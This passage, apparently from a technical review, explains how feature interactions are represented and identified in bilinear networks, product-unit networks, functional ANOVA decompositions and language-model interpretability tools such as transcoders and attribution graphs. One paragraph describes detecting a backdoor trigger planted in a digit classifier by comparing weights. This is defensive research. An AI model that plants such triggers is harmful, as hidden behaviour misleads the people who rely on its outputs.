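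Removing the cross terms makes the eigenvectors' contributions easy to add up, but a single eigenvector can still be misleading or lack a simple meaning. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. They expect a negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel these activations. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 combined two slants of the digit, one in its positive values and the other in its negative values.

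### Negation in a small language model

In a language model, the inputs to a layer are activations rather than words or pixels, so the entries of Q have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in the activations and rewrote the interaction matrices in terms of those features. They studied a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on short, simple stories.

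One learned feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions pair features for negation with features that favor negative words such as "bad". Features of the same kind interact little with each other, so the layer computes something close to a logical AND of the two kinds. If the story so far makes "bad" a likely next word and the current word is "not", the prediction shifts towards "good".

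The matrix for this learned feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite. A product of the sentiment feature p and the negation feature q would give this pattern, because pq equals ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)². If only p is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If q is present as well, the first square grows and the second shrinks. Activations computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ones, and 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

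They also examined many learned features in this model and in two larger ones with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On inputs where the feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depends heavily on how long the sparse autoencoder is trained. Training one autoencoder 16 times as long as another raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore reflect an undertrained autoencoder rather than a complicated layer.

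The method needs meaningful output directions, which weakens the claim that interactions can be read from the weights alone. A shallow classifier supplies one direction for each class, but in a deeper model the directions come from autoencoders trained on data. Pearce and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees that each eigenvector has a single meaning. When many eigenvalues are large, requiring eigenvectors to be orthogonal may make them harder to interpret.

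Bilinear models perform only slightly worse at this scale. With equal amounts of training data, a bilinear language model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common design that also multiplies two sums but passes one through a smooth nonlinearity first. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and SwiGLU's was 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing the nonlinearity during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for the same time with the nonlinearity kept, and the gap was still shrinking.

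### Stacked layers

Each added bilinear layer can double the order of the interactions, so L layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. With three layers and a grayscale image of 1,024 pixels, that polynomial can have about 3 × 10¹⁹ coefficients, too many to list in a matrix.

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues work backwards through the layers. Each eigenvector of the top layer becomes an output direction for the layer below, which has its own eigenvectors, and so on. With 300 dimensions, this gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit for two layers and 27 million for three. In a two-layer MNIST network, usually only two top-layer eigenvalues stood out for each digit, so a reader could follow the main branches. Pearce and colleagues doubt that the procedure will be useful by itself for very large models or models with attention.

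Stacking layers also makes it harder to keep effects separate. If the first layer computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and the second squares that sum, the result contains 2x₁x₂x₃x₄, a four-way interaction. To pass the sum on unchanged, the second layer has to multiply it by a constant. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) therefore add a constant input in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, so the network can include low-degree terms as well as high-degree ones.

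Dooms and colleagues also developed a method that ranks the directions within each layer by their importance to the whole network. In a three-layer network that classified photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions between layers without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Multiplications by the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices in the first two layers, so those layers mostly added patterns together and the last layer did most of the multiplying. They could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where the eigenvectors looked like digits.

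That success depended on the network making little use of its capacity for high-order interactions. Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may have complex interactions across several layers, which are harder to interpret. Their networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, although they describe the accuracy as equal in the abstract.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the similarity between two such polynomials layer by layer, which makes it possible to compare networks whose coefficient tables are too large to write out. Their measure equals 1 only when two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor. It would give 1 for the separated and mixed squaring networks, and 0 for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, even though those two functions have identical Integrated Gradients scores at (1, 1, 1, 1).

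Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond, which it did 96% of the time. Comparing outputs on ordinary images barely revealed the change, but comparing weights did reveal it, most clearly for the output "9". The weight comparison needed no example of the diamond, but it didn't identify the diamond as the cause. The researchers acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes better than attributing them to components, and that the method doesn't apply to most leading models because those aren't polynomials.

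### Units with learned exponents

A bilinear unit always multiplies two sums. A product unit can multiply any number of inputs and learns an exponent for each:

x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … = exp(w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …)

A single unit can therefore represent x₁x₂x₃ or x₁/x₂. The logarithm requires positive inputs. One version of the network ensures this by applying a ReLU and adding 1, and another uses complex numbers. Both versions add each block's result to its input, which makes training more stable.

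In June 2026, *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* reported a small difference in spread, based on one training run. On the Friedman-1 benchmark, the ordinary network scored 0.504 and the complex product network scored 0.492, where 1 means evenly spread over the top ten pairs.

In a November follow-up, *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) replaced the SHAP-based scores with the two-feature test, averaging its absolute value over many pairs of inputs. They also repeated the training with different random seeds. In Friedman-1, only x₁ and x₂ interact, through the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂).

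| Network | Share of interaction strength on {1, 2} | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 31% | 0.170 |
| Product units, real numbers | 32% | 0.159 |
| Ordinary, complex numbers | 27% | 0.186 |
| Product units, complex numbers | 61% | 0.078 |

Every network ranked the true pair first in every repetition and gave it almost the same absolute strength, but false interactions were weaker in the complex product network. Ten features form 44 false pairs, so even when the true pair's share was 31%, the average false pair was about 5% as strong as the true one, compared with about 1.5% in the complex product network. This network also had less than half the prediction error, so some of the improvement probably comes from fitting the function better.

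Multiplication alone doesn't explain the result, because the product network with real numbers did no better than the ordinary one. Complex exponentials produce sines and cosines, which may suit a target that contains a sine, but the complex product network also did best on a target without one, x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆x₇ with 20 irrelevant features added. It ranked all nine pairs within the two products above every other pair, while the other networks put only three of the nine in their top nine. Their errors of 0.13 to 0.14 suggest that they had hardly learned the four-way product, since a model that had learned only the first product, and learned it exactly, would have an error of about 0.11.

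Li and colleagues tested four networks on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, again with 20 irrelevant features, and all four found both pairs every time. The ordinary networks had therefore learned the right interactions, whether or not their hidden units mixed them. Li and colleagues point out that product units multiply learned hidden values rather than the original features, and the researchers don't try to read interactions from the exponents.

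The results on real data are less clear. The complex product network had the lowest average error on three of five datasets, but an ordinary network with similar shortcut connections was most accurate for concrete strength, and a plain ReLU network was most accurate for yacht resistance. For concrete, every network spread its interaction strength almost evenly over the top ten pairs. For California house prices, the top ten pairs held 60% of the interaction strength in the complex product network and 56% in the ordinary network. Nobody knows the true interactions in these datasets, so greater concentration doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. The complex product network took 2.0 to 2.4 times as long as the ordinary one to make predictions.

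### Sums of products of one-feature functions

Some models give up hidden units altogether and multiply curves, each of which depends on one feature:

f(x) = Σ sₖ · gₖ₁(x₁) · gₖ₂(x₂) · …, summed over the products k

Liu and Hiabu call a product of this kind separable, which differs from additive separability. The function exp(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) is a single product of four curves, but it contains interactions of every order and can't be written as a sum of functions of fewer variables. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is fully additive, but writing it exactly as a sum of such products takes four of them. The running example, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, is simple in both senses because it is a sum of two parts, each a single product of two variables.

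The logarithm of a single positive product is additive, so product form suits data whose effects multiply. On a social mobility dataset where earlier research had found multiplicative effects, Liu and Hiabu's model had an error of 9.5, compared with 17.7 to 21.7 for boosted trees, random forests and an Explainable Boosting Machine. They consider the Explainable Boosting Machine the better interpretable choice when the effects are mostly additive.

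The main advantage of product form is that a reader can plot it. Averaging a product over all features but one gives the remaining feature's curve, multiplied by a constant. The same average over the whole model may hide a feature's effect. In Liu and Hiabu's example, x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), the factor 1 + x₃ averages to zero, so the average effect of x₁ is flat even though x₁ matters a great deal. Their curves for the individual products recovered the quadratic effect of x₁.

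However, the products can cancel one another just as hidden units can. Liu and Hiabu require every curve to be positive, so that a higher curve always means a larger product, and they subtract some products from others. For features between −1 and 1, one way to write x₁x₂ in this form is

½(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) + ½(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) − 1

Each of the two products contains main effects of x₁ and x₂ that the function lacks, and they disappear only in the sum.

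The same thing happened in their model of California house prices. The first stage's curves were high at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying them also predicted high prices in the inland desert, at the longitude of Los Angeles and the latitude of the Bay Area, and the second stage subtracted the excess. Liu and Hiabu also warn that the curves aren't unique, because different sets of products can fit the same data equally well, especially when some combinations of feature values never occur.

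## When is a separated interaction a fact about the data?

Curves that multiply one another aren't the only parts without a unique reading. The same problem affects models that give every effect its own small network. Park and colleagues illustrate it in their work on SCAN with a function of two features:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

An additive model with one network for x₁, one for x₂ and one for the pair could learn either side. The two versions would make identical predictions, and neither would have an entangled unit. But the curve for x₁ would rise in one and fall in the other, so readers could draw opposite conclusions about x₁'s effect in the same function.

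When features are 0 or 1, even the type of interaction can seem to change. The product x₁x₂ is a logical AND, but it also equals x₁ + x₂ − max(x₁, x₂), which is two main effects minus a logical OR. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives similar examples and shows that trained models have the same problem. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the interaction term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. This came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared once the researchers moved the main effects out of the interaction.

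### Centring the parts

The functional ANOVA's rule that each part averages to zero over any one of its own features removes this freedom. Take x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average output is 5/4, which becomes the constant. If we fix x₁ and average over x₂, we get 3x₁/2 + 1/2, and subtracting the constant leaves the main effect of x₁. The same steps give the main effect of x₂, and whatever remains is the interaction:

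5/4 + (3/2)(x₁ − 1/2) + (3/2)(x₂ − 1/2) + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

These averages use only the function's total output, so both versions of the function lead to the same parts.

Lengerich and colleagues do this for trained tree models by subtracting the average of each row of a pair's table and adding it to the main effect of the row's feature. They then do the same for the columns, and repeat until every average is zero. The predictions never change, so neither does the accuracy. Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, instead build the zero-average rule into every tree, because the individual parts would otherwise be unstable.

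Centring can also change what a benchmark tests. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined simulations from an earlier study of whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants. The "interaction only" data used x₁x₂, while the "synergistic" data used x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After centring, the two datasets have equally strong interactions and differ only in their main effects, which are three times as large in the synergistic data.

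### The choice of reference distribution

Centring gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen a distribution to average over. For independent features with means m₁ and m₂,

x₁x₂ = m₁m₂ + m₂(x₁ − m₁) + m₁(x₂ − m₂) + (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

so the slope of x₁'s main effect is the average of x₂. When both features are uniform between −1 and 1, as in the running example, the product is a pure interaction. When they are uniform between 0 and 1, main effects account for 6/7 of the variance and the interaction for only 1/7, so a GAM would explain about 86% of the variation instead of none. If x₂ instead ranged from −1 to 0, the main effect of x₁ would slope downwards.

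The interaction is present in every case, and the two-feature test still detects it because that test doesn't average over anything. The distribution determines how large the interaction is relative to the main effects. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore use the same model and correctly report different main effects for age.

Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate COMPAS, a score that guides bail decisions by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that the main effects varied considerably in strength depending on whether they averaged over the observed data, a uniform distribution or a mixture of the two. A claim about how strongly such a score depends on a defendant's characteristics is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution used for averaging.

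### Correlated features

Averaging over one feature at a time treats the features as independent. If they are correlated, the averages include combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight. An alternative rule averages only over combinations that do occur, and requires each part to average to zero whenever a smaller group of its features is held fixed.

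Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, prove that this rule gives a unique decomposition under a condition on the data. However we split the features into two groups, the density of each combination of values must be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, instead prove uniqueness when no group of features determines another exactly and the dependence between groups does not come too close to that limit. They also point out that a different rule could give a different decomposition, so the uniqueness depends partly on a convention.

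Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works out the parts of x₁x₂ when both features have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is ρ. Each feature then has the main effect

ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x² − 1)

and the interaction's share of the variance works out to (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²)². That share is 100% with no correlation, 36% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1% at 0.9. When x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the product is nearly x₁², which a curve in one feature can represent.

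The two versions of SHAP imply different decompositions of the same function. The interventional version, which ignores the correlation, leaves all the variation of x₁x₂ in the interaction. The observational version can assign effects to features that the model doesn't use. Bénard's example is sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with six features that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The observational version gives the unused feature x₅ a main effect of about 0.5(x₅² − 1). Under the rule for correlated features, x₅ gets no effect and x₃ gets a main effect of 0.4(x₃² − 1).

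The decomposition can be defined for correlated features, but *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls computing it a difficult and open problem, since the simple formulas apply only to independent features. Bénard's algorithm estimates the parts from a sample of data, but it relies on the model being constant within boxes, which is true of tree models but not of ReLU networks.

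### When the data fit more than one interaction

So far the function was known and only its division into parts was in doubt. The data may also leave the function itself undetermined. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are equal in every example. Then

(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) − (x₁x₄ + x₂x₃) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄) = 0

so a separated network with the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} fits exactly as well as one with the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3}. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If x₁ and x₃ instead have a correlation of 0.99, and the features are otherwise independent and standard normal, choosing the wrong pairs adds an error of only 2% of the output's variance. A modest amount of noise could hide that.

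Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study this problem in models that predict one time series from the recent values of others. Their prediction is a constant plus one term for each source series j:

fⱼ(xⱼ) · gₖ(xₖ) · …

The base function f gives the source's own effect. Each gate g is a positive function of another series, called a modulator, and strengthens or weakens that effect. Every gate must average to 1, since otherwise we could double a gate and halve the base function without changing their product.

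Kuskova and colleagues describe two ways terms can be ambiguous. One is leakage between terms when features are correlated. If the outcome is simply x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the average outcome rises by 0.8 for each unit of x₁, even though x₁ has no effect. They conclude that a unique attribution needs an additional convention. That is too strong for a sum A(x₁) + B(x₂). If the data fill a whole rectangle of values, A and B are unique up to a constant however strong the correlation is, and a model that fits both together can separate them. Terms that share a feature are ambiguous even when all the features are independent, because we can add any function of the shared feature to one term and subtract it from another.

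The other source of ambiguity is data confined to too few dimensions. If two modulators xₖ and xₗ are always equal, a gate of exp(xₖ) has the same effect as a gate of exp(xₗ), or as the two gates exp(2xₖ) and exp(−xₗ) together, apart from a constant that the base function can absorb. It is then impossible to tell from the data which modulator matters, or even whether xₗ strengthens or weakens the effect. The order of an interaction can be ambiguous too, since x₁x₂x₃ becomes the two-way interaction x₁²x₂ when x₃ equals x₁.

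Their main theorem gives conditions that rule out both problems. Any two versions of the model that make the same predictions on the data must then have the same modulators, base functions and gates. The conditions are:

- Terms for different sources can't cancel one another. This holds if the features are independent and no feature appears in two terms.
- The data fill a connected box of feature values without gaps.
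- The base functions and gates are continuous, and no base function is zero throughout a region.
- Every gate averages to 1, and every listed modulator has some effect.

A second result, which uses the decomposition of Chastaing and colleagues, allows terms to share modulators, but a source still can't modulate another source's term. Both results assume that the true relationship has the form of the model and that its average behaviour is known exactly. They don't guarantee that training on a limited sample will find the right modulators. In simulations with five series, training found them in none of five runs with 1,000 time steps, four of five with 5,000 and all five with 25,000.

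### Checks before and after training

Kuskova and colleagues propose a check that needs only the inputs. It computes the effective rank of the candidate modulators' recent values,

r = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. For two features with equal variance and correlation ρ, this equals 2/(1 + ρ²). It falls from 2 with no correlation to 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9. In a simulation with two modulators and two past values of each, the maximum was 4. Raising the correlation between the modulators lowered the effective rank from 3.00 to 1.54, and at correlations of 0.99 and 1 none of the ten runs found the right modulators.

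A high effective rank doesn't guarantee success. Points spread evenly around a circle have the maximum rank of 2, yet each feature determines the square of the other. A low value can have a harmless cause. If two independent series each have a correlation of 0.8 between one time step and the next, their effective rank is about 2.4 out of 4, even though there is no confusion between the two series. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing similar sets of candidates than as a universal cut-off.

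The second check is to retrain the model from a different random start and see whether it finds the same modulators. Disagreement is strong evidence that the result is unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because both runs can make the same mistake. This can happen, for example, if the true modulator is missing from the data or the true interaction has a higher order than the model allows.

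The theorem covers only the gated model, but other models may recover interactions just as well. With independent sources, the gated model found the right modulators in 12 of 15 runs, while a model with unrestricted pairs found the right pairs in all 15. All three failures came from the same random seed.

### Three real datasets

Kuskova and colleagues applied both checks to air pollution, economic development and stock markets. They tested two hypotheses on the pollution data:

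| Data | Hypothesis | Effective rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air, ozone | Temperature modulates the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone | 4.04 to 4.12 | Temperature ranked first at all four stations |
| Beijing air, particles | Wind speed modulates the effect of fine particles on a broader particle measure | about 3 or lower | Wind speed never ranked first |
| Development indicators | Investment modulates the effect of resource income on economic growth | reported as high | Two runs chose different modulators |
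| Stock market volatility | The S&P 500 modulates how volatility spreads between other markets | 1.49 to 1.97 | Two runs agreed on the top modulator 44% of the time |

The ozone result matches textbook chemistry, and temperature's score was 2.0 to 59.3 times that of the next candidate. The paper lists the Beijing runs as stable, but the detailed results show agreement between stations rather than between random starts. The four stations are in one city and share much of their weather, so they are not independent tests.

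The development data covered 265 countries and regions from 1970 to 2023. One run selected investment and the other selected trade openness, and the gated model predicted worse than a model without interactions (an error of 1.26, compared with 1.19). Kuskova and colleagues present this as a case where the inputs were varied enough but the interaction was still unstable. But they give the effective rank as 4.47 out of 4, which their own formula doesn't allow, so the example is weak evidence that a high rank isn't enough to make an interaction stable.

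In each run on the stock market data, the top modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the next one, yet a different modulator often came first in a second run. A large lead within one trained model is therefore poor evidence that the data support its top modulator.

### From the model to the world

When x₁ and x₃ are always equal in the training data, one network may learn x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and another x₁x₄ + x₂x₃. Integrated Hessians or the two-feature test can correctly identify the pairs each network learned, but neither pairing is a fact about the data. The two-feature test also changes x₁ while holding x₃ fixed, so it depends on the network's outputs for inputs unlike any in the data. Anyone who wants to learn about the data should repeat the search on several retrained networks and check that the test inputs are realistic.

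Building the separation into the architecture doesn't solve this problem, because the finished model shows only one set of pairs, even if another would have fitted equally well. SCAN's selection theorem doesn't help, because it applies only to data without duplicate features.

How to treat correlated features also depends on whether the question concerns the model or the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two versions of SHAP on one question of each kind in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the features' average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional ranking, because the observational one gave credit to features that the model hardly used. In the other test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and they found more of those 40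 with the observational ranking. The model used some genes from correlated groups and ignored others, so the interventional ranking, which was faithful to the model, missed genes that mattered. Both models were linear, so the difference between the rankings came from correlations and not from interactions.

An interaction that every accurate model shares may still not describe cause and effect. Sunlight drives the reactions that form ozone, and sunny days are often warm. Models trained on temperature but not sunlight could consistently show that temperature changes the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone, even if much of that influence came from sunlight. To separate the two, researchers would need measurements of sunlight or an experiment that varies light and temperature independently.

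## What changes when the features are learned directions inside a language model?

Researchers studying feature interactions in a language model first have to find the features, whereas a dataset may already have named columns for features such as temperature and sunlight. A transformer, the usual design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens, while the fully connected blocks process each token's list separately and add their results to it. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for learned features, which are directions in the activations that stand for some property, such as being about basketball. The two-feature test would work on these features too, but current methods find them only approximately.

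### Shared storage and shared computation

One obstacle is superposition, in which a layer stores more learned features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer of two units stores three learned features, p, q and r:

- h₁ = p − ½q − ½r
- h₂ = (√3/2)q − (√3/2)r

The directions for p, q and r are 120° apart. We read each property by taking the inner product of the activations with its direction and applying a ReLU. If p is 1 and the other two are 0, the reading for p is 1. The inner products for q and r are −½, which the ReLU turns into 0. When p and q are both 1, the reading for each is only ½. Three properties therefore fit into two units as long as they rarely occur together.

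Both units are polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated properties. They aren't entangled, because each is a plain weighted sum and the example has no interactions to mix.

The mixed squaring network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has four units for its four input features, so it has enough dimensions, yet every unit combines both products. This is entanglement, which concerns how a layer computes the effects of features, whereas superposition concerns how it stores them. Finding the directions for p, q and r solves the storage problem, except for the interference when they occur together. Finding the features isn't enough to resolve entanglement, since we know the squaring network's input features from the start and still can't assign any unit to a single product.

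### Mixing with units to spare

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe superposition as one suspected reason for polysemantic units in language models. It can't be the only reason, because trained networks also produce such units when they have more hidden units than the task needs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 true-or-false inputs and one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units to tell whether both inputs were true in at least one of eight pairs. Eight hidden units would have been enough, one for each pair, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for x₁ and x₂.

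Training gave each pair a code, a set of several units on which both inputs have positive weights. The code for x₃ and x₁₁ had six units, one of which also served three other pairs. Such overlaps cause false signals that are weaker than the true ones. For example, x₃ and x₄ belong to different pairs and share only two of these units. Units with negative output weights reduce the false signals further, because they respond when one member of a pair is true without the other.

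Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. The same is true of the squaring units, where only a few angles keep the two products separate.

The codes still made it possible to read the formula from the weights. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose values correlated most strongly with its own. When there was enough training data for the network to generalize well, this method nearly always recovered every pair. The method would fail on the mixed squaring network, where every absolute weight is 1, so it depends on training giving partners similar weights.

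Each code also uses some of the network's positive weights, which limits how many codes fit. In another experiment, the formula combined groups of four inputs out of 32, and errors began roughly when the number of groups reached the number of hidden units. With 32 hidden units, about 16 have positive output weights, and each of those has about 16 positive input weights, for a total of about 256. A group needs four of these input weights on the same unit, so there is room for about 64 placements, or two for each of 32 groups. Errors appeared once the average fell below 1.5 to 2 placements per group. This explanation is unusually complete, but it covers only Boolean formulas, mostly in networks with one hidden layer.

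### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For language models, researchers usually train a second network to find the learned features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations x from a longer list z in which only a few entries are active:

z = S(ReLU(Ex + b)), x̂ = Dz + c

Here S keeps only some of the entries, for example the 64 largest. Each row of E is a direction to read, and each column of D is a direction to write. In the example with p, q and r, a good autoencoder would have one entry for each.

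An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model but not how a block computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an autoencoder's features typically combine a very large number of hidden units, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature to another through all those units either produces a circuit too large to work with or confuses what happens on one input with what happens in general. They therefore use a transcoder, which takes the block's input and predicts its output through a wider layer with few active units.

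*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder in a model built so that each block's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active unit. It reports that the transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and that its vectors matched the true ones 52.6% better by cosine similarity. The test favours the transcoder because the blocks have exactly the form it assumes, which may not be true of blocks in ordinary language models.

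### Tracing an output

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its learned features reads the activations at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. Substituting the transcoder's predictions for the real blocks' outputs gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, they therefore build a local version that adds back whatever the transcoder missed and keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. This version reproduces the original model's output exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that turns each learned feature on or off.

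An attribution graph shows this computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active learned features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from node s to node t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the linear paths from s to t. The incoming edges of a learned feature add up to its value before the threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

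For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. On the first path, some learned features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the learned features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

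The two-feature test explains why the network needs this intermediate step. Before its threshold, a learned feature's value g is additive in the two numbers, so

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

If a learned feature is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must too. The feature is then also on for a sum of 4 or 6, so no single step can produce a feature that is on exactly when the sum is 5.

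### What holds for one prompt only

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that freezing the nonlinearities makes the model linear only around the given input. A graph can therefore have clearly separated paths and still not show whether two learned features interact. Suppose p and q each have a weight of 1 into t, and t equals p + q if that sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. When p and q are both 1, the graph has two edges of size 1 and t is 2, whether the threshold is 0.5 or 1.5. If the threshold is 0.5, either feature alone would give a t of 1, so on these values their effects add, but if it is 1.5, either alone would give 0, so t requires both. Switching off p and running the model again would distinguish the two cases.

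Part of the weight between two learned features is the same for every prompt. Ignoring attention, this part is the inner product of the first feature's output direction and the second's input direction. These "virtual weights" could describe the model across all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found many of them hard to interpret. Millions of learned features share the same activations, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Weighting each connection by how strongly the two features are active together removes many of these cases, but it also changes the ranking in other ways. It misses inhibition too, because a feature that always keeps another one off is never active together with it.

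Restricting the domain works better. Among the learned features active on two-digit addition problems, most virtual weights made sense and connected the same kinds of steps as the graph for 36 + 59. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also reports that graphs for different prompts share a stable core of learned features. The size of each edge still depends on the prompt. Adler and colleagues make the stronger objection that such circuits show what influenced what on one input but not the function the network computes across all inputs.

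### What the replacement leaves unexplained

The largest transcoders still miss part of what the blocks compute:

| | 18-layer test model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for the 18-layer model only on prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Without corrections, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts. Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, on its own task prompts.

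In the local version, the missing part appears as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no incoming edges. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. With separate transcoders at each layer, 37% traced back to the tokens. When a request to write malware was disguised with odd capitals and scrambled words, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse. The influence scores also use absolute edge weights or drop the negative ones, so two large effects that cancel can both look important, as in Garson's algorithm.

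Freezing attention hides another part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. Graphs also omit inactive learned features by default. In Haiku, some learned features that promote a "can't answer" response turn off when the model recognizes a name, which can be why it answers. The same problem arises in the mixed squaring network at (1, 1, 1, 1), where units b, c and d are zero but determine which features form pairs.

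The local version matches the original on the given prompt by construction, so a stronger test is to perturb both and compare how they respond. One layer after a perturbation, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over later layers. Across pairs of learned features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second when the first was removed.

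Cross-layer transcoders can also get the number of steps wrong. Suppose a model computes two XORs in one layer and combines them with an AND in the next. A cross-layer transcoder could detect the four input patterns that make the answer true and write the answer directly from the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean model and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of all the vectors a learned feature writes, joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a total length of √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature for each layer gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the shortcut receives a smaller penalty.

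### How many learned features are single units?

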